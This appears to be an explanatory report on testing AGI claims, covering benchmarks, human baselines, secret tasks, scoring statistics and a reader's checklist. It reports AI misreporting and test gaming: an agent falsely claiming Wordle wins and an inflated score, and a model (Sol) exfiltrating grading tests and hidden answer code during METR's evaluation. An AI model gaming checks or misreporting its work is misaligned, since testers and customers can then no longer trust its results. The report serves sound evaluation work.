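| Problem solving | Combining other faculties to overcome an obstacle | Plan how to get a large sofa up a narrow staircase |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Find a compromise between two colleagues who each misunderstand what the other wants |

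Good tests already exist for parts of perception, problem solving and world knowledge. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

Software benchmarks do little to fill these gaps. A coding agent can score well without being able to judge how reliable its work is, because it can run a test suite to check. The agent in the Odoo study had no such check, and it reported success even when it had failed.

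To get more tests, DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. From March 17 to April 16, 2026, entrants could submit tests of the four neglected faculties and of executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with results due on June 1. A month is long enough to build a promising test, but a prize alone doesn't show that the test has the secret tasks, independent audit and scores from a broad sample of adults that the framework also requires.

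### The 2025 scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

An earlier scheme went further and gave models a total score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus, the critic of Huang's announcement, was a co-author. The paper adapted ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical studies of people's test scores. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

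| Domain | Example of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
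| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores describe old models, but the scheme is still useful. Programming isn't one of the ten domains, so a record coding score adds nothing to the total unless the system also improves at something else. But the scheme gives little weight to some faculties that DeepMind considers neglected. Attention and metacognition have no domain of their own, and working out what other people believe is worth only 2 points.

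Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses, a practice they call "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories may get by if someone puts a company's entire code into its prompt. They expect this to fail on work that builds up weeks of context. DeepMind's framework is more lenient because it is based on what a system can do, not how it does it. If an agent's notes file preserves what it needs for weeks, a tester judging the whole agent has good reason to give it credit.

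### How much the weights matter

Equal weights make the total easy to calculate but hard to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed score adds 9 points to its total, though it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total could hide such a failure and recommend reporting the separate scores (the cognitive profile) along with the total.

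Other formulas give very different totals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score in which strength in one domain can't fully make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 gets about 24% on this measure, while the paper gives its ordinary average as 58%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) assigns half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a system with full marks for everything else would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from the list they adapted. Neither choice is a mistake, but a reader who sees only the total score can't tell which choice produced it.

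Choosing tasks by ability helps because the list of domains comes first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a developer then can't quietly drop the domains in which its system does badly. It also notes that covering ten domains doesn't show that a system can cope with new conditions.

AI abilities may also divide differently from human ones. Repeating a list of numbers backward strains a person's working memory, but it is easy for a model that has the list in its prompt. A test that isolates an ability in people may therefore measure something else in a model.

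### Work from 44 occupations

Taking tasks from real jobs avoids having to guess which mental abilities matter for work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks.

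Experts in the same occupation graded the 220 public tasks by comparing unlabeled work from models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists a score of 84.9% for the more recent GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Readers can't tell from that gain how close the model is to matching professionals.

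Human graders can judge qualities that a program would miss, such as whether a presentation suits its audience. But they are expensive and don't always agree. In the GDPval study, two experts made the same choice 71% of the time.

The tasks also come with all the information a worker needs, whereas real jobs often involve finding out what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the model they tested did worse. Their tasks exclude manual work, work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, and anything that requires people to communicate with each other.

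GDPval covers only 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks are also longer, taking experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GDPval's public tasks. A high score on both sets would still not measure ability in most occupations.

The Remote Labor Index takes about 250 projects from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and also relies on people to judge the results. Freelance projects are real work that someone wanted done. But they can usually be handed to a stranger, so they exclude much of the work that employees do by drawing on their knowledge of a company and its staff.

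### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was designed to cover more fields without human graders. It sorts computer-based occupations into 55 fields, from law to agriculture, and more than 250 experts helped build it. Many of the tasks are projects that had taken these experts days or weeks. By June the benchmark had 1,490 tasks, but about a fifth were still awaiting quality checks and only 150 were public.

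By the researchers' count, SWE-bench covers 5 of the 55 fields, the Remote Labor Index covers 14, and GDPval covers 16. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, as expected, since its makers drew up the list. The comparison is more useful for showing how few of the fields a software benchmark covers.

Scripts grade most of the tasks. When an agent plans the path of a machine tool, for example, a script can first check whether the tool would hit anything. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the agent gets partial credit for how closely the finished surface matches the correct one. For videos and other results that are hard to measure, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about what they show.

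The difference between partial credit and a full pass is large. These are the June results for GPT-5.5 in Codex:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed in full | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Results also varied by field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, with average scores of roughly 55% to 85%. They scored below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get more practice at tasks close to programming than at specialized professional work.

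Automatic grading restricts which tasks can enter the benchmark. The organizers would reject "design a game with monsters", because no script can test whether the game is good, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Both tasks need technical skill, but only the first requires deciding what would be fun. An automatically graded benchmark will tend to leave out this kind of decision, even if it covers every field.

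### Scores since September

OpenAI published these scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | Not listed | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not listed | 70.2% |

Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is probably also a partial-credit score. If so, Astra may have completed far fewer than 59% of the tasks. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7% on the same exam, but that model passed only 22% of the tasks in full in June.

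By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the partial-credit measure, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. That would raise the score from 59.3% to about 64.5%, if the tasks and settings hadn't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, though Fable's score excluded nine of the 122 tasks because a fallback model had worked on them.

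AutomationBench tests routine business processes. Astra's lead over Sol was 23 points in OpenAI's results but only 9 points on AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's version, so the apparent improvement depends on which result a reader sees.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. In the original OSWorld, the benchmark's makers wrote the tasks, and programs checked the computer's final state. OpenAI ran OSWorld 2.0 without internet access and gave partial credit, and its table lists Opus 5 at 70.2%. The software company Vellum reports a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, about five points ahead of Opus 5, which puts Opus 5 at about 37%.

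Partial credit can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different task files and Anthropic's models scored zero on the strict one whenever their safeguards intervened. Partial credit still matters for practical use, because an agent that fills in nine of ten fields correctly may score 90%, but someone has to check all ten to find the mistake.

Tests based on occupations are the best evidence for a claim about paid work, but companies can train their models for them. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Such training is sensible for a product used at work, but it makes a high score on these tests weaker evidence of generality.

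### Wordle and other games as general tasks

Developers can do less to prepare an AI for tests that use new games and invented rules. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known example, but other tests use longer tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes UltraHorizon, in which an agent sees only part of a world and is not told its rules, and EdgeBench, in which an agent learns from a single environment for 12 to 72 hours.

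Familiar games can be informative too, if the agent has to do everything a human player does. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) tried this with three *New York Times* games. Their main agent was an early version of Claude that could see a screen and control a mouse and keyboard.

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and the game colors each letter to show whether it is correct. Claude already knew the rules. It found the website, dealt with the privacy notices and often recovered when a click failed. But it solved only 17 of 63 puzzles and falsely claimed to have won 42. In one game it typed WALK, which is too short, and then started the next guess without deleting it. This left WALKM on the board, which isn't a word, and Claude could enter nothing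 more. It kept naming guesses and finally declared victory.

When the researchers operated the website and sent pictures of the board, a chatbot version of Claude solved 34 puzzles and OpenAI's o1 solved 50. The researchers considered o1 about as good as a skilled human player when it had the right information. o1 misread the color of fewer than 2% of letters, but one mistake could ruin a game. At a 1% error rate, a model would have an 18% chance of misreading at least one of the 20 letters in four guesses.

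The other games had similar problems. In Flashback, where the player places historical events on a timeline, Claude understood the order of events but kept putting them slightly too low on the screen. It also reported scoring 20 points in a game where it had earned 16. In Face Quiz, it operated the game well and identified 37 of 52 people, but its score depends mainly on which faces it had seen in training.

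Perez-Cruz and Shin conclude that testers should put a difficult problem inside the complete task a person would face. They consider the objection that a general system might be a collection of specialists, with one model choosing among them. They reply that this model would still need to detect when a specialist made a mistake. That is a good reason to include complete tasks, though a tester who wants to know why a system failed will also need narrower ones.

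Current models are much better at the skills Claude was weak in. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness adapted to it, and OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a screen. Models should therefore misread colors and miss clicks much less often than they did in early 2025. These results are only indirect evidence about Wordle, and they don't show how often a model now wrongly reports a win.

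Wordle is a general task, but it isn't new, and even in a new game the player usually doesn't have to satisfy anyone else. Testers can also invent tasks that are more like work. For example, an agent could study a fictional country's customs rules and then classify shipments under them. This task still requires ordinary reading and office skills, but the agent can't have memorized the answers.

### Tasks that become programming

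Many of these tasks can become programming tasks once an agent has a code interpreter. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, but most agents used it much less than that and wrote commands or scripts instead.

Agents that wrote scripts still had to understand the work. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They also think agents sometimes wrote scripts because they didn't know how to use the proper software.

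One task in AA-AnalystAgent, Artificial Analysis's test of work with spreadsheets and reports, requires the agent to calculate how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. Adding up the figures takes a few lines of code, but the agent first has to decide which entries in the expenditure reports count as medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. Arithmetic is unlikely to have caused its errors on the rest.

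Whether programming disqualifies a task depends on the purpose of the test:

- In a test of one ability, a task is no longer suitable if the program supplies that ability. A script that stores and reverses a list tells the tester nothing about working memory.
- In a test of paid work, the agent may use code if the result meets the standards of the occupation. An employer has no reason to reject accurate accounts because a script produced them.
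- In a test of new games, code is acceptable if the claim is about an agent that can program.

A set of tasks can still be too close to software even if each task is acceptable. A test drawn from ten occupations is narrower than it looks if the agent handles all ten by transforming files. A tester can check for this by running the agent again with only a screen, mouse and keyboard. If the score drops sharply, much of the performance depended on programming, though some of the drop may come from clumsy use of the screen, so the tester should also read the logs. The set should also include tasks where code offers little help, such as changing someone's mind in conversation.

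### What remains thin

Physical work is the most obvious omission. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam deliberately select digital occupations, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills. DeepMind's framework counts control of a body or robot as part of generation, but it doesn't cover touch in detail. A developer can reasonably limit its claim to work on a computer, but it then has to state that limit, because "most economically valuable work" includes a great deal of physical work.

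Care work is hard to test even when it involves no physical contact. Perez-Cruz and Shin say an AI doctor would have to do more than make a diagnosis. It would also have to listen to the patient, notice what they don't say, find the relevant parts of their medical history, order tests and reconsider as results arrived at different times. A medical exam tests little of this. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI reported for Astra, grades written answers, so a good score doesn't show whether the model would notice that a patient was frightened or had misunderstood the treatment.

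The benchmarks have the same problem with managing people. A model may write a good performance review but be unable to settle a dispute between the people it describes. GDPval excludes communication between individuals. Forrester, a consultancy, accepts that AGI has arrived but considers collaboration Astra's weakest area. Forrester says current models don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a tester could measure both abilities.

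Tests of learning over weeks are also rare. Most long tasks end when the agent reaches its goal, as *E-Commerce Bench* points out, so they don't show whether the agent would use that experience the next time. An agent could spend 20 hours on one project and learn nothing that helps with another. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses connected professional assignments, so experience from earlier ones can help with later ones. Scores could still rise just because the later assignments are easier, so a tester needs to compare the agent with a copy that starts each assignment without memory of the earlier ones.

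### A sample task list

A tester could combine the three approaches in a table like this one. Each row represents a family of tasks, since a single example would provide little evidence. The middle column gives an estimate of how much of the task an agent could do by programming.

| Task | How far code helps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault in a private program | Almost entirely | A software score for the same agent, to compare with its other results |
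| Correct 500 supplier records under a written company policy | Mostly | Office work in which breaking a rule produces no error message |
| Calculate one kind of spending from several inconsistent reports | Partly | Choosing evidence before calculating |
| Place an animal from one video naturally into another | Partly | Visual judgment and specialist software |
| Rewrite a lesson after reading 30 pupils' wrong answers | Very little | Education, where models did worst on Agents' Last Exam in June |
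| Play several new games using a screen and mouse | Partly | Learning rules without instructions |
| Study a fictional country's customs rules, classify 40 shipments, then adjust when three rules change | Partly | Learning from a text and dropping old habits |
| Answer 200 questions from many fields and give the chance that each answer is right | Very little | Metacognition |
| Edit a long report while watching for a rare warning in another window | Partly | Attention to two things at once |
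| Agree on a monthly work schedule with six people whose wishes conflict | Partly | Negotiation and managing people |
| Interview a patient, played by an actor, three times over three weeks as test results arrive | Very little | Care, and remembering a person between meetings |
| Guide a beginner through repairing a dripping tap by video call | Very little | Practical knowledge of physical work, without needing a robot |
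| Keep a small shop's accounts for six weeks, with corrections from the owner | Partly | Learning over weeks, measured against a copy of the agent that starts afresh each week |

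## Setting the test conditions and reading the result

After a tester chooses the tasks, the result still depends on who has seen them, which people take the same test and how the scores are combined. In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose three stages. Testers would first run the system on tasks covering all ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally build a cognitive profile showing the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

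The proposed first stage uses held-out tasks, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. They should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. For example, a system that does well on multiple-choice logic questions should also have to answer some in its own words.

### Keeping the tasks secret

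ARC Prize restricts access to its three sets of games to different degrees. Anyone can download the 25 public games, so a developer may have built a harness for them or trained a model on them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) removed the benchmark's name and the games' real labels from what its agents saw. It warns that a model could still recognize a game by its appearance and treats its near-perfect scores as results for the public set only.

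ARC Prize has to send the 55 semi-private games through a company's servers whenever it tests that company's model. ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some may leak over time. It therefore plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Only a few trusted parties have access to the 55 fully private games.

Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the earlier ARC puzzles. A model generates more puzzles of the same kind and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles without anyone seeing a secret one.

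ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave colors as numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, which is ARC's color code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but that material could all have been public. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

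ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. That makes sense if public scores start out higher. But in the same policy, ARC Prize describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as the harder ones, so semi-private scores should start out higher and a leak would widen the gap. The gap also closes without any leak once a system scores close to 100% on both sets. A better check would be to hold back some tasks until after a model's release, then see whether the model does worse on them than on older secret tasks that people find equally hard.

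### Astra's changing scores

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed why outsiders need to check results. OpenAI published its announcement on September 3, withdrew it, and put it back with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. These are the largest changes:

| Result | First version | Changed to | Evening of September 4 |
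|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. It added that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. But it said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

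TNW thought the changes mostly favored Astra, but the evidence is weak. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Claude models gained one to two points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also reversed the change to Astra's hallucination rate within about a day.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that companies can do this quickly and that it helps their marketing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI reran tests for this reason, but its announcement reported the best result from any reasoning-effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score at maximum effort, 98.6%, but the published page used the 99.9% it got at high effort.

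Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if the settings make no difference. If six settings are equally good and chance varies each result with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result will be about 2.5 points too high on average. OpenAI disclosed this practice, but a reader should still allow for it when comparing Astra with a model tested once.

Reuel and Hardy's more serious criticism is that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2.0% is due to chance. If each rate came from 100 answers, the difference would be about four errors against two, which could easily be chance, but with 5,000 answers it would be 210 against 100, which would need another explanation.

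Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores moved just before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to say what they changed about the test. OpenAI now does some of this in a dated log in Astra's system card. On September 22, it wrote there that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

Outside testers also differ in how independent they are. ARC Prize runs its own tests, and three outside academics review its methods, though not each result. It accepts donations from AI companies but says donors can't influence what it tests or publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

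### When the agent cheats

METR had a different problem when it evaluated Sol, which often cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

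Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How a tester scores cheating can change an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, solves 10 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if the tester counts it as success and 71% (10 out of 14) if the tester discards those 6 tasks.

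Discarding the attempts can bias the result, because it removes the tasks on which the agent was most likely to cheat. For Sol, this left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR already had few tasks of that length.

Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a claim about useful work. A customer who asked for a faster program and got one that only fools the speed test has not received what they asked for. But this method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

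A tester can get a better answer by fixing the bug, stating the rule more clearly and running the task again. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may reduce cheating. The tester should also read a sample of the successful attempts, since undetected cheating counts as success under every method.

This problem matters most for agents that can program. According to NIST, the US standards institute, running code gives an agent many more ways to find unintended solutions. Even in a task outside software, such as bookkeeping, a coding agent could search the computer for the answer file.

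### Which humans?

The second stage is to test people. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They set this minimum because much real work relies on knowledge people acquire by that point. Participants should take the test under the same conditions as the AI.

Human baselines in existing benchmarks come from very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for interactive tasks, compares its AI with the human results from four of these benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 tested members of the general public, AI GameStore recruited 106 people online, and Baby Vision used 16 adults with university degrees. GameWorld tested two computer science graduate students, and *VISTA* used only the less experienced one's results, so "human level" in that comparison means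 one student's performance.

The choice of people can reverse a verdict. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test of financial analysis. Adults in general average 40, with a standard deviation of 15, and professional analysts average 80, with a standard deviation of 10. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the comparisons come out like this:

| Compared with | Result for a system scoring 70 |
|---|---|
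| A representative sample of adults | Better than about 98% |
| Professional analysts | Better than about 16% |
| The best of 10 adults, who would typically score about 63 | Ahead |
| The best of 1,000 adults, who would typically score about 89 | Behind |

Comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults suits a claim about ordinary human ability, but it sets a low bar for specialized skills. Most adults can't program, so even a weak coding agent would rank near the top. A claim about replacing workers needs a comparison with people who do the job.

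Comparing an AI with the best human performers suits a claim of superintelligence, but the result depends on how many people the tester recruits. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate, and they use the 99th percentile as their highest example instead. Estimating that percentile still requires a large sample, because in a group of 100 it depends on a single person.

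ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median result among only the people who completed it. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the sixth-best result. An AI that matches it does better than four of the ten. ARC Prize records only two finishers among 12 attempts at sp80. The baseline there is the slower of those two, so an AI that matches it does better than ten of the 12. The same score can therefore represent an ordinary performance in one game and an unusually good one in another.

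A whole panel's score can also be mistaken for one person's. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists humans at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes the second test look slightly easier for people. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 tasks, while the technical report on ARC-AGI-2 implies that its human figure should be about 53%. A system that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 would be well below humans if their score is taken as 100%, but above them if it is taken as 53%.

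Human results also depend on motivation. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, people had up to 30 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Participants were paid mostly for attending, so they lost little pay by moving on from a hard game. The study left out the sessions of people who made hardly any effort, but the remaining results probably still reflect patience as well as ability, and so somewhat understate the average person's ability.

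### How far chance can move a score

Before placing a system among these people, a tester needs to know how precise its score is. Suppose a system solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. If the tester drew the tasks at random from a much larger range, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136

or about 14 percentage points either way. The system's success rate on the whole range could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 1 point would take more than 9,000.

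The formula doesn't work for perfect scores, where it gives a margin of zero. A system that solves all 55 tasks in a test could still fail about 5% of the wider range of tasks, since a system with that failure rate would have a 1-in-20 chance of solving all 55.

The margin is also larger if the tasks resemble each other. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten groups of five, and a system that solves one task in a group always solves the other four. The test then contains only ten independent tasks, and the margin is about 30 points.

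Comparing two systems is easier if both attempt the same tasks, because the tester can ignore the tasks on which they agree. Suppose one system scores 60% on a set of 50 tasks and the other scores 70%. The second solves seven tasks that the first fails, and fails two that the first solves. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the 10-point lead is weak evidence that the second is better.

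### Repeated runs and their cost

Running the same tasks again shows how much a system's results vary between attempts, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative. If a system always solves 30 of the 50 tasks and always fails the other 20, ten runs give the same information as one, and the margin of error stays at 14 points. If it has a 60% chance of solving each task, ten runs reduce the margin to about 4 points. Real systems fall between these two cases, so a report of "500 attempts" should also give the number of different tasks.

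Repeated runs also allow a company to define success in different ways. If a system has a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure is relevant when someone can easily recognize a correct answer, such as a proof that a computer can check. The second is more relevant to an employer whose agent files tax returns without supervision.

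Cost limits how much a tester can repeat. ARC Prize runs each test once, and five runs like Astra's 99.9% run would have cost it around $94,000. A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new tasks and repeat a small part of the test to estimate how much the results vary. Claims about reliability are an exception, because only repeated attempts can support them.

Testers should report any spending limit and how many runs reached it. Burnell and colleagues also want response speed measured, because a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

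### One profile, different verdicts

In the third stage, the tester combines the results for each faculty and compares them with the human sample. The simplest method is to average the scores on that faculty's tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might give more robust results. It estimates each task's difficulty and each test taker's ability together, so it can adjust for some people receiving harder tasks than others.

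The rule for turning a profile into a verdict can determine which system wins. Suppose System A scores at the 99th percentile on seven faculties and the 30th on three, while System B scores at the 70th on all ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile | 78 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 69 | 70 |
| Faculties above the human median | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lowest percentile | 30 | 70 |

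A has the higher ordinary mean. B is very slightly ahead on the geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more. Only B meets a rule that requires every faculty to be above the median, and neither reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

The mean is suitable for choosing a system when its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A company might give A the work that A does extremely well and leave the rest to people. Even then, the company should weight each faculty by how much its work depends on it. If A's three weak faculties are learning, memory and social cognition, it could be a poor choice for a job that involves getting to know clients over several months.

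A claim to match the generality of human intelligence must be judged by whether every faculty is above the median, because a high mean can hide a weakness that would refute the claim. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is stricter. Even B could fail it, since a system above the median in learning overall might be unable to learn a particular skill that people can learn.

Neither rule fits OpenAI's definition, which concerns a share of paid work. A cognitive profile can help explain why a system fails at some jobs, but Burnell and colleagues say it can't replace tests of complete work.

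The rule that every faculty must be above the median is also stricter than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in 11 would pass. A system that passes is therefore more evenly able than most people. The rule can still be right for a claim about the whole range of human abilities, but calling such a system merely average would be misleading.

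Random test errors make the rule even harder to meet. Suppose a system is above the median on all ten faculties, but each test has a 10% chance of placing it below. If those errors are independent, the system will pass all ten tests only about 35% of the time. A tester could use new tasks to retest any faculty where the system scored close to the median. But retesting only the failures would favor the system, so the tester should also retest the narrow passes.

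### A checklist for a new claim

1. **What would refute the claim?** Look for a named system, a definition and a required level of performance. Without them, the results may be impressive but they can't settle whether the system is AGI.
2. **How much of the evidence comes from outside software?** Set the coding and cybersecurity results aside and see what remains. Then check whether the rest meets the standards of each field, or only shows that the agent's code ran.
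3. **Did the same agent produce all the results?** If the harness changed between tests, find out who changed it and what they knew about the tasks.
4. **Could the developer have prepared for the test?** Secret tasks are better than public ones, and tasks of an unfamiliar kind, written after the developer finished the system, are better still.
5. **Who were the humans?** Find out how many there were, how they were chosen, what tools and time they had, and whether the human figure describes a typical person, an expert or the best result from a group.
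6. **Who ran the test, and who could stop them from publishing?** If it was the developer, look for a second result from someone else.
7. **What happened to attempts that cheated?** If there were many, ask for the score with those attempts counted as failures and as successes.
8. **How many different tasks were there?** For scores near the middle of the range, 100 divided by the square root of that number gives the approximate margin in percentage points. With 50 tasks it is 14, and with 400 it is 5.
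9. **Is the score from one run, an average or the best of several?** Check the cost and the reasoning setting too, and whether customers can buy the same version.
10. **What is the weakest result?** An overall score can hide it, and so can leaving out a benchmark that the company used to report. Compare the announcement with the one for the previous model.
11. **Have the numbers changed?** Look at an archived copy of the page. A correction with an explanation is a good sign, while an unexplained change is a reason to wait for an independent test.
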